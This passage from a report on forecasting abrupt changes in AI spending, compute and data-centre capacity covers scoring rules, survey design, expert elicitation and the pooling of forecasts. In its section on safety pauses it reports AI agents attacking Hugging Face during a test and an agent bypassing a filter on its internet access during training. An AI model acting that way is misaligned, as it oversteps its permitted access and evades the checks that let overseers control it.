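If a forecaster gives $100 billion as the 75th percentile for next year's investment, the penalty is 0.75 × 20 = 15 points if the outcome is $120 billion, but only 0.25 × 20 = 5 if it is $80 billion. An estimate that is too low receives three times the penalty of one that is too high by the same amount. The forecaster therefore minimizes the expected penalty by naming the value that the outcome is three times as likely to fall below as above, which is the true 75th percentile.

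These incentives have limits. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top performers can reward people for exaggerating. Many questions also will not resolve until 2030 or 2040, and few people will take much more care today for a possible prize in fifteen years.

The panelists also write rationales, which came to 1.7 million words in the first three waves, over 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. Human and AI judges award prizes for the best ones, using criteria that FRI keeps secret to stop panelists from tailoring their rationales to them. LEAP typically asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so a rationale may be the only place where someone like Ben explains that he has a jump in mind.

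### The dispute over the scenario question

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow-progress scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. LEAP then asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. FRI's paper, published on 10 November 2025, reported this predicted share as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

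Later that month, Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may well think that candidate is 90% likely to win. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal then described how far a predicted vote share and a probability can differ.

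A version of titotal's example with simpler numbers runs as follows. A panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it comes, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. The share she should expect on average is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

LEAP scores single-number answers by their squared error, so her best answer is this average, 36%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be the median, 20%, which also differs from her 23% chance.

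The same calculation can work backwards from her answer to the probability she gives rapid progress. If she expects the panel to vote as above and answers 23%, that probability is only about 4%. If she expects 10% of the panel to choose rapid progress wrongly, instead of 20%, it is about 16%. The survey never asked panelists how reliable they thought one another, so nobody can convert the published figure into a probability. The two would be equal if panelists expected everyone to vote for the correct scenario.

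It is also unclear which question people answered. The scenarios took up more than three pages, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question. Many others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, the original report described those answers correctly by accident.

FRI corrected the wording by early December. The paper now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario, though copies with the old wording are still online. FRI's researchers defended the question because it can be scored. In 2030 people may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone will be able to count the votes. They also pointed out that the paper's main findings did not depend on this question. Both points are fair, but a survey could ask for the probability of each scenario as well. titotal suggests asking for that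 first, without scoring the answer, and then asking scored questions about the panel.

Forecasts of abrupt shifts could easily cause the same confusion. A forecast that 30% of a panel will say in 2029 that the AI boom has ended might mean a 30% chance of a clear collapse, or near-certainty of a mild slowdown that 30% of the panel would call the end.

### Forecasts conditional on a scenario

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used similar scenarios but asked for probabilities. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Each participant forecast economic growth and other figures for 2030 and 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid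 AI progress by 2030. Participants also gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, and the three probabilities had to add up to 100%.

This design allows a check that separate questions do not. If the forecasts are averages, they should satisfy

overall forecast = sum over the scenarios of (probability × forecast in that scenario).

Medians don't follow this formula exactly, but an overall median must still lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. The researchers contacted people whose answers failed such checks and let them revise. In most surveys, researchers never learn whether a strange answer was a mistake or what the respondent actually believed.

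The economists' answers also show how an overall forecast can hide a large conditional change. Their median forecast for yearly US growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, which they gave an average probability of 14%. Treating these medians as averages gives growth of about 2.4% in the other two scenarios, so the rapid scenario raises the overall forecast by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A survey that asked only for the overall forecast would have shown hardly any effect from the rapid scenario.

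Asking for both parts also shows where people disagree. Karger and colleagues found that disagreements about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. In a survey on AI spending, the same method could show whether people disagree about the chance of a chip shortage or about how companies would respond to one.

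The survey took eight hours on average and paid experts $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts whom the researchers contacted finished it. Each scenario also combines several developments that may not happen together. Software could advance as in the rapid scenario while robots advanced as in the slow one, and a participant would still have to decide which scenario was the better match.

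### Structured protocols

In the surveys described so far, people answer alone, although LEAP's panelists can compare their forecasts with the others' once the results are out. Several older protocols test the experts first or have them respond to one another's reasons.

The RAND Corporation developed the **Delphi** method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire privately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary without names, usually the median, the spread and the main arguments. The experts then revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers stop changing. Anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to whoever is most senior. In an early trial that Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Over five rounds, their answers narrowed from a hundredfold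 range to roughly a twofold one, though this didn't show that the answers were accurate. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, provides better evidence. Delphi groups did better than a simple pooling of separate answers in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties.

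**IDEA** stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first research a question on their own and give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. They then see one another's answers and discuss with a facilitator why they differ. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, and the facilitator averages these without requiring the experts to agree. Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the method with 76 participants in eight groups, who predicted 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled answers almost always did better than individual answers, and discussion improved them further, partly because it clarified what the questions meant. The same clarification would have been useful for LEAP's scenario question.

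**SHELF**, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims to get experts to agree on one probability distribution. The experts receive a dossier of the evidence and some training in probability. Each privately writes down a plausible range, a median and quartiles. A facilitator fits a curve to each person's answers and shows the group all the curves, and the experts discuss why they differ. The group then agrees on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. There is less evidence for SHELF. Williams and colleagues (2021) compared it with equal weighting and with Cooke's method, using experts' forecasts for one clinical trial. SHELF did best, but a result from one trial is weak evidence about forecasts of AI spending.

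**Cooke's method** skips the discussion and tests the experts. Each gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for a set of seed questions, often about ten, whose answers the researcher knows or soon will. An expert's weight is then

weight ∝ calibration score × information score,

where the calibration score measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated percentiles, and the information score is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all. Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 studies by using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. On a combined measure of calibration and information, weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, because calibration on the test questions was actually somewhat worse.

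That trade-off calls for caution when experts are estimating abrupt shifts. Seed questions about AI would probably concern things like next quarter's capex, which stays close to its trend in most quarters. An expert who gave a narrow range around the trend would score very well until the first abrupt shift. SHELF and Delphi have a different weakness. If one member of a group has a good reason to expect a collapse and the rest do not, the search for agreement may persuade the others, or it may pressure that member into giving way. IDEA at least retains each member's private second estimate.

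*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 specialists, notes that expert judgement is expensive to collect and prone to bias, and typically needs an experienced facilitator. Participants also raised the possibility of using language models to simulate experts, but the paper warns that this could be circular, since AI systems would be estimating the risks of AI systems.

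### Supplied baselines and exponential growth

LEAP gives panelists background information and recent data with each question, so they don't have to look up the current value. This surely prevents some wild answers, but it can also pull estimates towards the number supplied. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are African. Although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question, the median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

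A supplied baseline is relevant information that experts are right to use, so its influence is hard to separate from good judgment. But errors in the baseline can carry over into their forecasts. LEAP told panelists that generative AI assisted with about 2% of American work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% for 2030. The study behind the 2% figure later revised it to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Given the new figure, an expert who forecast by multiplying the current value would have answered about twice as high, while one who pictured the workplace of 2030 might have given the same answer.

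Scenarios can also anchor estimates. Bouchard argues that LEAP's slow-progress scenario was ambitious, since it had robots loading dishwashers in some homes, and that offering it as the lowest option suggested to panelists that they should expect at least that much progress. One of the paper's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Giving two random halves of a panel different scenarios would show how much the choice of scenarios affects their estimates.

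For unlikely events, the units in which people answer can greatly change their estimates. Bouchard cites a 2023 FRI survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percent. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. Few people have a stable number in mind for something that rare. A 5% yearly chance of a break in AI spending is a much more ordinary probability, but researchers who ask about it should still try both formats.

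People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to continue series of numbers or curves that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped. This may be partly because people add where they should multiply. If training compute stands at 1, 5 and 25 in three successive years, someone who adds the latest increase of 20 expects 45 next year, but multiplying by five again gives 125.

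AI specialists understand exponential growth and can calculate it, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but the form of a survey may still encourage it. The median LEAP expert expected private AI investment, as measured by one data series, to rise from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030. Doubling in six years sounds bold but amounts to growth of 12% a year, and it is hard to know how many of the panelists worked that out. The survey could show the yearly growth that an answer implies and let people adjust their answer. But people would then be likely to compare it with the past growth rate, which might make a break seem less likely than it is.

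### From many answers to one estimate

Suppose ten panelists estimate the probability that AI capex will fall by half within a year. Six say 2% and four say 40%. The median is 2% and the mean is 17.2%. A third method averages the logarithms of the odds, p / (1 − p), which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

(0.0204^6 × 0.667^4)^(1/10) ≈ 0.082, or a probability of about 7.6%.

The highest of these estimates is more than eight times the lowest, although all three use the same answers.

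The median is defensible when extreme answers are likely to be mistakes, for instance because some people misread the question. Murphy and colleagues cite research in which it does well across many settings. But it performs badly when a panel splits into two camps, because it hardly reflects the size of the majority and then jumps when the other camp becomes the majority. Suppose six of ten experts say 2% and four say 40%. If two of the six switched to 40%, the median would rise from 2% to 40%, while the mean would rise from 17% to 25%.

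The mean treats each panelist as equally likely to be right about how the world works. It makes sense if the four have a coherent argument, say about how data centres are financed, that the six have neither accepted nor refuted. It also keeps a set of probabilities adding up to 100%, which is why LEAP used it for its scenarios. But averaging tends to pull forecasts toward the middle. If every panelist is well calibrated and each knows something different, the mean will not be extreme enough.

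The geometric mean of odds suits panelists whose answers scatter around a common value on the log-odds scale, where the step from 1% to 2% is about as large as the step from 10% to 18%. If everyone agrees on how strongly a piece of news favours a fall, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating afterwards. But an answer near zero can lower the pooled figure sharply while barely changing the arithmetic mean. If one of the six said 0.001% instead of 2%, the pooled figure would drop from 7.6% to 3.7%, and a single answer of exactly zero would reduce it to zero.

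For a panel as divided as this one, the mean is probably the best single number, provided the rationales show two real arguments and not four misreadings. The split should appear next to it. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends a chart that shades the middle half of individual forecasts. Here that range would run from 2% to 40%, which is more informative than any of the averages.

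Pooling quantile forecasts involves a similar choice. Karger and colleagues mainly report the median of everyone's 10th percentiles, the median of their 50th percentiles and so on, because this evens out random errors and may be more accurate. Taking medians can also erase a minority's belief in a jump. Suppose four of ten panelists share Ben's view of the invented company and the other six agree with him on everything except the jump. The six put their 95th percentile at about $4 billion and the four put theirs at $21.6 billion, so the pooled 95th percentile is about $4 billion.

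The alternative is to average the panelists' whole distributions, which keeps the jump with a probability of 4%. Even then it lies beyond the 95th percentile, so a reader would see it only in the full distribution or in the answer to a direct question. Some researchers trim extreme values before averaging in this way. Karger and colleagues cap economic growth at 10% a year, although some of their AI experts forecast far more. Capping is a sensible way to keep a few answers from dominating a measure of spread, but it would be the wrong choice in a survey about abrupt shifts.

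LEAP uses averaged distributions to measure how much of the variation comes from each person's own uncertainty and how much from disagreement. It fits a smooth curve to each expert's quantiles and then applies the identity

total variance = average variance within experts + variance of the experts' means.

Across all the questions in the first three waves that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. For the share of American work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the split was 53% and 47%. On that question, the middle half of the experts' medians ran from 9% to 30%, and the middle half of the averaged distribution ran from 7% to 35%.

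A chart that shows only the spread of the experts' medians therefore leaves out about half of the variation, and so does a typical expert's own range. The exact split is less certain than it looks, because variance depends heavily on extreme outcomes and LEAP asked for no percentiles below the 25th or above the 75th. The estimates beyond those points come from fitted curves. Each curve has a single hump, so fitting one to a belief like Ben's would remove the small second hump far above the first.

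## What experts say about sudden changes to come

Few forecasts directly estimate how likely a sudden change in AI's growth is. The clearest exception is an August 2025 pilot survey by FRI and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Most other forecasts give a level at some future date or the chance of passing a threshold, so readers have to compare them with the trend to see whether they imply a sudden change.

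### A threefold acceleration before 2029

In the pilot, 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. METR calls this a threefold acceleration because six years of growth would fit into two. The yearly growth factor would rise by much more than a factor of three. If effective compute grew tenfold a year from 2018 to 2024 (an invented round figure), a threefold acceleration would mean growth of a thousandfold a year for two years. On a logarithmic scale, the slope would triple.

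The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate that much, and saw the best chance in post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its main training run. Growth rates support their doubt about physical compute. Epoch AI found that compute for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, and six years at that rate is a factor of about 5,500. Starting from Grok 4, a developer would have to reach nearly 3×10^30 FLOP within two years, while the computing power of the chips sold grows only about 2.5-fold a year.

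Better methods would therefore have to supply nearly all of the acceleration. In the invented example, training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, which leaves 10 / 4.2 ≈ 2.4-fold yearly growth from better methods. If compute kept growing at that rate, methods would have to improve 1,000 / 4.2 ≈ 240-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about six times their old pace, compared with the threefold overall acceleration in the question.

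The 20% can also be turned into a yearly break probability, though only roughly. Growth at exactly the required rate has to begin by January 2027 if two years of it are to fit in before 2029. Counting from August 2025, that leaves about 1.4 years, and

1 − 0.80^(1/1.4) ≈ 15% a year.

If growth were even faster, it could begin later and still meet the condition. If the shift could begin any time before the end of 2028, the experts' figure is about 6% a year. The same calculation gives 2–6% for superforecasters. A base rate of 5–10% a year seemed reasonable for a break of any size in training compute, so the experts' figure is high for such a large change. However, effective compute could accelerate without a break in training compute.

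METR then asked how likely acceleration would be if AI systems outperformed human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. If each group's medians were the answers of one consistent person, the superforecaster could give such systems at most an 8 / 18 ≈ 44% chance, because otherwise the overall probability of acceleration would exceed 8%. The expert would have to be nearly certain that such systems are coming or think that they make little difference to the chance of acceleration.

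Neither group changed its forecasts much when asked to assume that AI would beat people on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, because many participants already expected that to happen by 2027. Assuming a consensus among specialists that AI could replace human researchers had a larger effect. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

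The two groups differed most over the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, which they expected to change energy use massively. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention. Someone who agrees with the superforecasters could accept a one-in-five chance of much faster AI progress and still expect electricity demand to stay near its trend.

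All of this rests on 18 people. With eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers. Even if they were a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median of all such experts would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, because

1 − 2 × (1 + 8) / 2^8 ≈ 0.93.

The participants disagreed by orders of magnitude on several questions, so such an interval can be very wide. They were also not a random sample, since METR invited people with research experience in machine learning or experience in forecasting AI. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive and found signs that some participants understood the terms differently.

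The gap between 20% and 8% could easily be due to chance. If it is real, there is some reason to trust the experts more, because *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) finds that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of progress by more than AI experts did.

### Data centre capacity

LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, included a question about hyperscale data centres, those with a capacity of 100 megawatts or more. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world had 36 gigawatts (GW) of such capacity in 2024. Panelists forecast the total for 2026, 2027 and 2030. For the end of 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 92 GW from experts, 86 GW from superforecasters and 83 GW from the public. The experts' median implies yearly growth of

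(92 / 36)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 17%.

At that steady pace, capacity would reach about 49 GW at the end of 2026 and 58 GW a year later. To reach the IEA's range for 2030, 62 to 108 GW, capacity would have to grow by 9.5% to 20% a year.

Recent growth has been faster, at least in the United States. S&P Global reports that grid power supplied to American data centres rose 25% in 2025, to about 64 GW. It has nearly tripled since 2020, an average increase of almost 25% a year. In June 2025, S&P's analysts expected only 58 GW by the end of the year. S&P's count includes leased and crypto-mining sites, which is why its US total can exceed the IEA's worldwide figure.

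The experts' median is compatible with a sudden stop. If hyperscale capacity grew 25% a year until early 2029 and then stopped growing, it would match their median of 92 GW at the end of 2030. LEAP's panelists may have expected steady growth at a lower rate or a boom followed by a halt, or they may have started from the IEA's projection and stayed close to it.

Market analysts forecast similar growth. JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* covers data centres of every kind. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* gives a separate figure for the largest operators, and ABI Research's *Hyperscaler Data Center Capacity to Surge More Than 6x by 2035* counts only the power that those operators' computing equipment draws. BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research business, forecasts capacity in the United States, and analysts at an S&P Global webinar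 forecast power demand.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Implied yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | Hyperscale capacity, world | 36 GW in 2024 to 92 GW in 2030 | 17% |
| Synergy Research Group | Hyperscale operators' capacity | More than threefold by 2031 | Over 20% |
| ABI Research | Hyperscalers' computing load, world | 24 GW in 2025 to 147 GW in 2035 | 20% |
| S&P Global | Data centre power demand | More than double from 2026 to 2030 | Over 19% |
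| JLL | All data centre capacity, world | Up 97 GW from 2025 to 2030 | 14% |
| BNEF | Hyperscalers' capacity, United States | Threefold in a decade | 12% |

These forecasts show smooth growth, which fits poorly with current spending. At 17% yearly growth, the capacity added each year rises from about 6 GW in 2025 to 13 GW in 2030. But the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose 84% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Unless each gigawatt becomes far more expensive, capex growth has to drop sharply for capacity to match the forecasts.

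JLL's figures lead to the same conclusion. It expects the expansion to require up to $3 trillion by 2030, including the tenants' computing equipment. The four companies' guidance for 2026 is at least $720 billion, and spending $720 billion every year would total $3.6 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Some of that will go on warehouses and on replacing old chips. Still, if JLL's total is right, capex should stop growing soon and will probably fall. That would be an abrupt change in spending, even though JLL forecasts smooth growth in capacity.

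### Thresholds far below the trend

In *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asks forecasters on its public platform whether an American entity, and separately a non-American one, will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. On 27 January 2026, its *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 86% for an American entity and 56% for a non-American one, up from 81% and 55% in mid-December. How strongly the 86% forecast suggests that the boom will continue depends on where the threshold lies.

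The threshold is only twice Grok 4's training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it would have passed the threshold in December 2025 and would reach about 10^28 FLOP, ten times the threshold, by the deadline. Growth would have to average less than 2^(1/1.9) ≈ 1.4-fold a year to miss the threshold. The remaining 14% is therefore the chance that growth nearly stalls among American developers, or that one of them passes the threshold but outsiders never learn enough to count the run. The question resolves on developers' statements or Epoch AI's estimates, so a run kept secret might not be counted. In July 2026 Epoch AI still knew of no run larger than Grok 4's, which is a reason to put the American figure somewhat below 86% now.

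The same caution applies to revenue. In June 2026, Metaculus, another forecasting platform, showed a 70% chance that the two largest AI labs would have a combined run rate above $1 trillion in 2030, based on forecasts from only nine people. OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest reported run rates add up to roughly $115 billion, without adjusting for differences in their accounting. At the 7.5-fold annual pace of early 2026, that total would pass $1 trillion in just over a year. Growth of about 1.7-fold a year would be enough to pass it by the end of 2030, so the forecast is compatible with an enormous slowdown in growth.

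Most forecasts of a fall in AI investment are indirect. LEAP asked experts about the market value of leading AI companies per employee, which was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert saw a 25% chance that it would be $13 million or less in 2026 and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. A drop to $13 million would be a fall of about 8%, so the lower range includes anything from a mild correction to a crash. The ratio can also fall because companies hire more people.

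BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,360 respondents at companies that buy AI. Only 6% of companies planned to pull back if their AI investments failed to bring the desired financial results within 12 months. This figure measures stated intentions, not the likelihood of disappointing results. The companies also expected to double their AI spending in 2026, and a recession could change many of their plans at the same time.

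### Automated research and sudden demand

Most of those who expect a large acceleration think AI systems will take over AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes a division between observers who expect this to speed up progress rapidly and others who see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

Whether automated research would produce a sudden change depends on how strongly progress feeds back into itself. Let A be the efficiency of AI methods. In the standard economic model of research, more research effort makes A grow faster, but ideas also become harder to find as A rises. If AI does the research, effort itself rises with A, and when the supply of computing power is fixed,

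growth rate of A ∝ A^(m − β),

where m measures how strongly better AI increases research effort and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If m is smaller than β, progress slows gradually even though machines do all the work. If m is larger, progress speeds up, and the time until it is three times as fast is

(1 − 1/3) / ((m − β) × g),

with g the initial growth rate in natural logarithms. For methods that improve 2.4-fold a year, g = ln 2.4 ≈ 0.88. If m exceeds β by 0.2, the tripling takes almost four years, long enough for forecasters to watch the curve bend. If it exceeds β by 1, the tripling takes nine months and would look like a break in almost any yearly series. Researchers can so far only guess at the difference.

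The main objection concerns computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptic's case that researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips as well as clever researchers. AI could make each experiment more useful, but once it had done so, progress would slow as good ideas ran out. Economists express this with a production function in which labour can only partly replace capital. In one simple version, with labour L and computing power K both starting at 1,

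research output = 2 / (1/L + 1/K).

An unlimited supply of AI researchers would then only double research output. That doubling could happen quickly and would be a real shift, but it is much smaller than the change METR asked about.

AI researchers disagree about how much the computing bottleneck matters. Some of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought AI could save a lot of computing power by catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early, while others expected only a small effect. The gains would probably be largest in small experiments, where most of the work is writing code. But small experiments can't always replace large ones, because some new methods work only at large scale.

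So far the evidence suggests a gradual acceleration. In a survey on AI use by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. The multiple would then rise 25% in the coming year, after rising 54% in the past year. The true values may be lower. METR's own staff gave the smallest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overrate how much AI speeds up their work.

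The AI Futures forecasters also expect coding productivity to grow somewhat faster over time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update (2026)* finds that events have moved at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to very rapid progress. This is weak evidence about whether the scenario's most dramatic acceleration will happen, because it comes late in the story.

LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, shows how hard it is to tell what panelists expect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The level was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, and gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight in 2030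 would mean doubling only every two and a half to three years. Together, the answers imply an abrupt slowdown around New Year 2027, but more likely the two questions led people to think in different ways. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on the second question, giving 2028 for eight hours.

New products can produce a shift much sooner than automated research can. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 analysis that found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. You and Bye likewise link the 2026 revenue boom to better coding agents. A developer can release a new model to millions of customers in a day, so revenue can jump within a quarter. Data centre capacity takes years to follow. Capex can respond earlier, but companies then have to find sites, chips and power.

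### Power, chips, lead times and finance

Most arguments for a slowdown begin with physical limits, most of which would slow growth gradually. S&P Global's *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure* (2026) expects developers to finish some proposed facilities late and never build others. But the sites have different suppliers, local grids and planning authorities, so their delays will not all begin in the same month. If projects slipped by six months on average, capacity growing at 17% a year would gradually fall about 7.5% below its previous path over a year or more.

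Developers also have some warning. Epoch AI reports that a $500 billion data centre programme with a site in Abilene, Texas, had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026 and was on course for more than 9 GW by 2029. Analysts can track the construction. BNEF says companies could buy fewer chips than it currently models, or builders could add data centres and power at unprecedented rates to house the number it models. In the first case, chipmakers' sales would fall quite suddenly if customers cancelled orders for chips they had no room for.

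The limit on the length of training runs is even more predictable. Epoch AI expects developers to reach it around 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord also expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute. Developers will reach the limit at different times, so even a permanent change in slope could take a year or two to show in the data.

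Finance is the limit most likely to cause a sudden fall. The big technology companies' capital spending now about equals their operating cash flow, so its further growth depends increasingly on lenders and investors, who can all react to the same bad news within days. Some LEAP panelists attributed high valuations and the rapid building of data centres to a bubble. The credit insurer Coface warns of overcapacity and finds that high and low forecasts of demand for AI computing differ by 80% on average. A company that builds for the high forecast can therefore find half of its new capacity unused.

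Total AI spending is more likely to change suddenly when it is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI reports that five companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. If one of five equal spenders halved its capital spending, the group's total would fall by 10%, and the others might take the cut as a sign that they had overbuilt too. But these companies could also keep spending through a downturn, because they have cash from other businesses and fear falling behind.

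A financial shock would affect the four quantities at different speeds. Capex could drop within two or three quarters, once builders had finished work already under contract. Data centre capacity would keep rising before flattening, since finished buildings would remain even if their owners ran short of money. Training compute might even hold up, if developers could rent unused chips cheaply. A forecaster who expects a crash should therefore give capex a high chance of an abrupt shift and capacity a much lower one over the same two years.

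### Safety pauses and regulation

A developer can also stop training because it decides continuing is unsafe. In August 2026, after its AI agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Axios reported that the pause covered training intended for deployment. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

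A second pause at OpenAI was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had bypassed a filter on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training in which its most capable models used tools. The company set no date for resuming, which the Associated Press reported would depend on OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards.

A decision to pause training takes effect at once, unlike a shortage of power. A two-week pause barely matters, but at fivefold yearly growth a three-month pause leaves a developer's training compute a third below its old path. But builders keep finishing data centres and chipmakers keep delivering chips during the pause, so the developer may have more computing power when it resumes and can catch up with a larger run. The pause might not show up in the series for the largest run at any company unless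 the company that stopped was about to set the record.

Regulation could have a more lasting effect, depending on its form. A law that required a month's inspection before every large run would lower training compute once, by about 13%, without changing its growth rate. A binding cap on the size of runs would stop the largest run from growing once developers reached the cap. The cap would have to cover every leading country to stop growth worldwide. Forecasters answering the RAND question gave a 56% chance of a non-American run, so they don't regard American companies as the only ones able to train at that scale.

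The METR pilot, LEAP's capacity forecasts and RAND's January consensus all predate the pauses of 2026. Updated forecasts should put a much higher probability on short interruptions, since OpenAI alone announced two pauses within six weeks. There is less reason to expect a lasting shift, though there would be much more if several developers stopped their largest runs together or if one could not restart for six months.

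## How calibration is checked when few questions have resolved

In METR's 2025 pilot, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration of effective compute before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If no such acceleration occurs, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 1.15 to 1 (0.92 / 0.80). If one does, it will favour the experts by 2.5 to 1 (0.20 / 0.08). Neither result would settle which probability was better, because that takes many resolved questions, and very few questions about abrupt shifts in AI have resolved.

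### Coverage and three scoring rules

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecasters' stated intervals. If someone gives 90% intervals for twenty quantities, about eighteen outcomes should fall inside. But a forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage by giving nine intervals too wide to miss and one that is sure to miss, so researchers also look at sharpness, which is how narrow the forecasts are. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), which describes a software package for scoring forecasts, treats sharpness as useful only if the forecasts are calibrated.

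The other three measures are proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. In the versions used here, lower scores are better. One is the Brier score, the squared error that LEAP uses for its prizes. Another, the logarithmic score, is

−ln(probability given to what happened).

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for unlikely events. Suppose capex halves within a year, after one forecaster gave that a 2% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Lower is better on both scores. Their Brier scores are 0.96 and almost 1, so the first forecaster gets little credit for the higher estimate. Their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters more reason to distinguish unlikely events from nearly impossible ones.

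Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. The FluSight influenza forecasting challenge capped the penalty at 10, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the capped score is no longer proper. With the cap, a forecaster who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance scores no worse by calling it impossible.

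The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for quantities such as revenue. If F(x) is the probability that the forecaster gives to an outcome no higher than x, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

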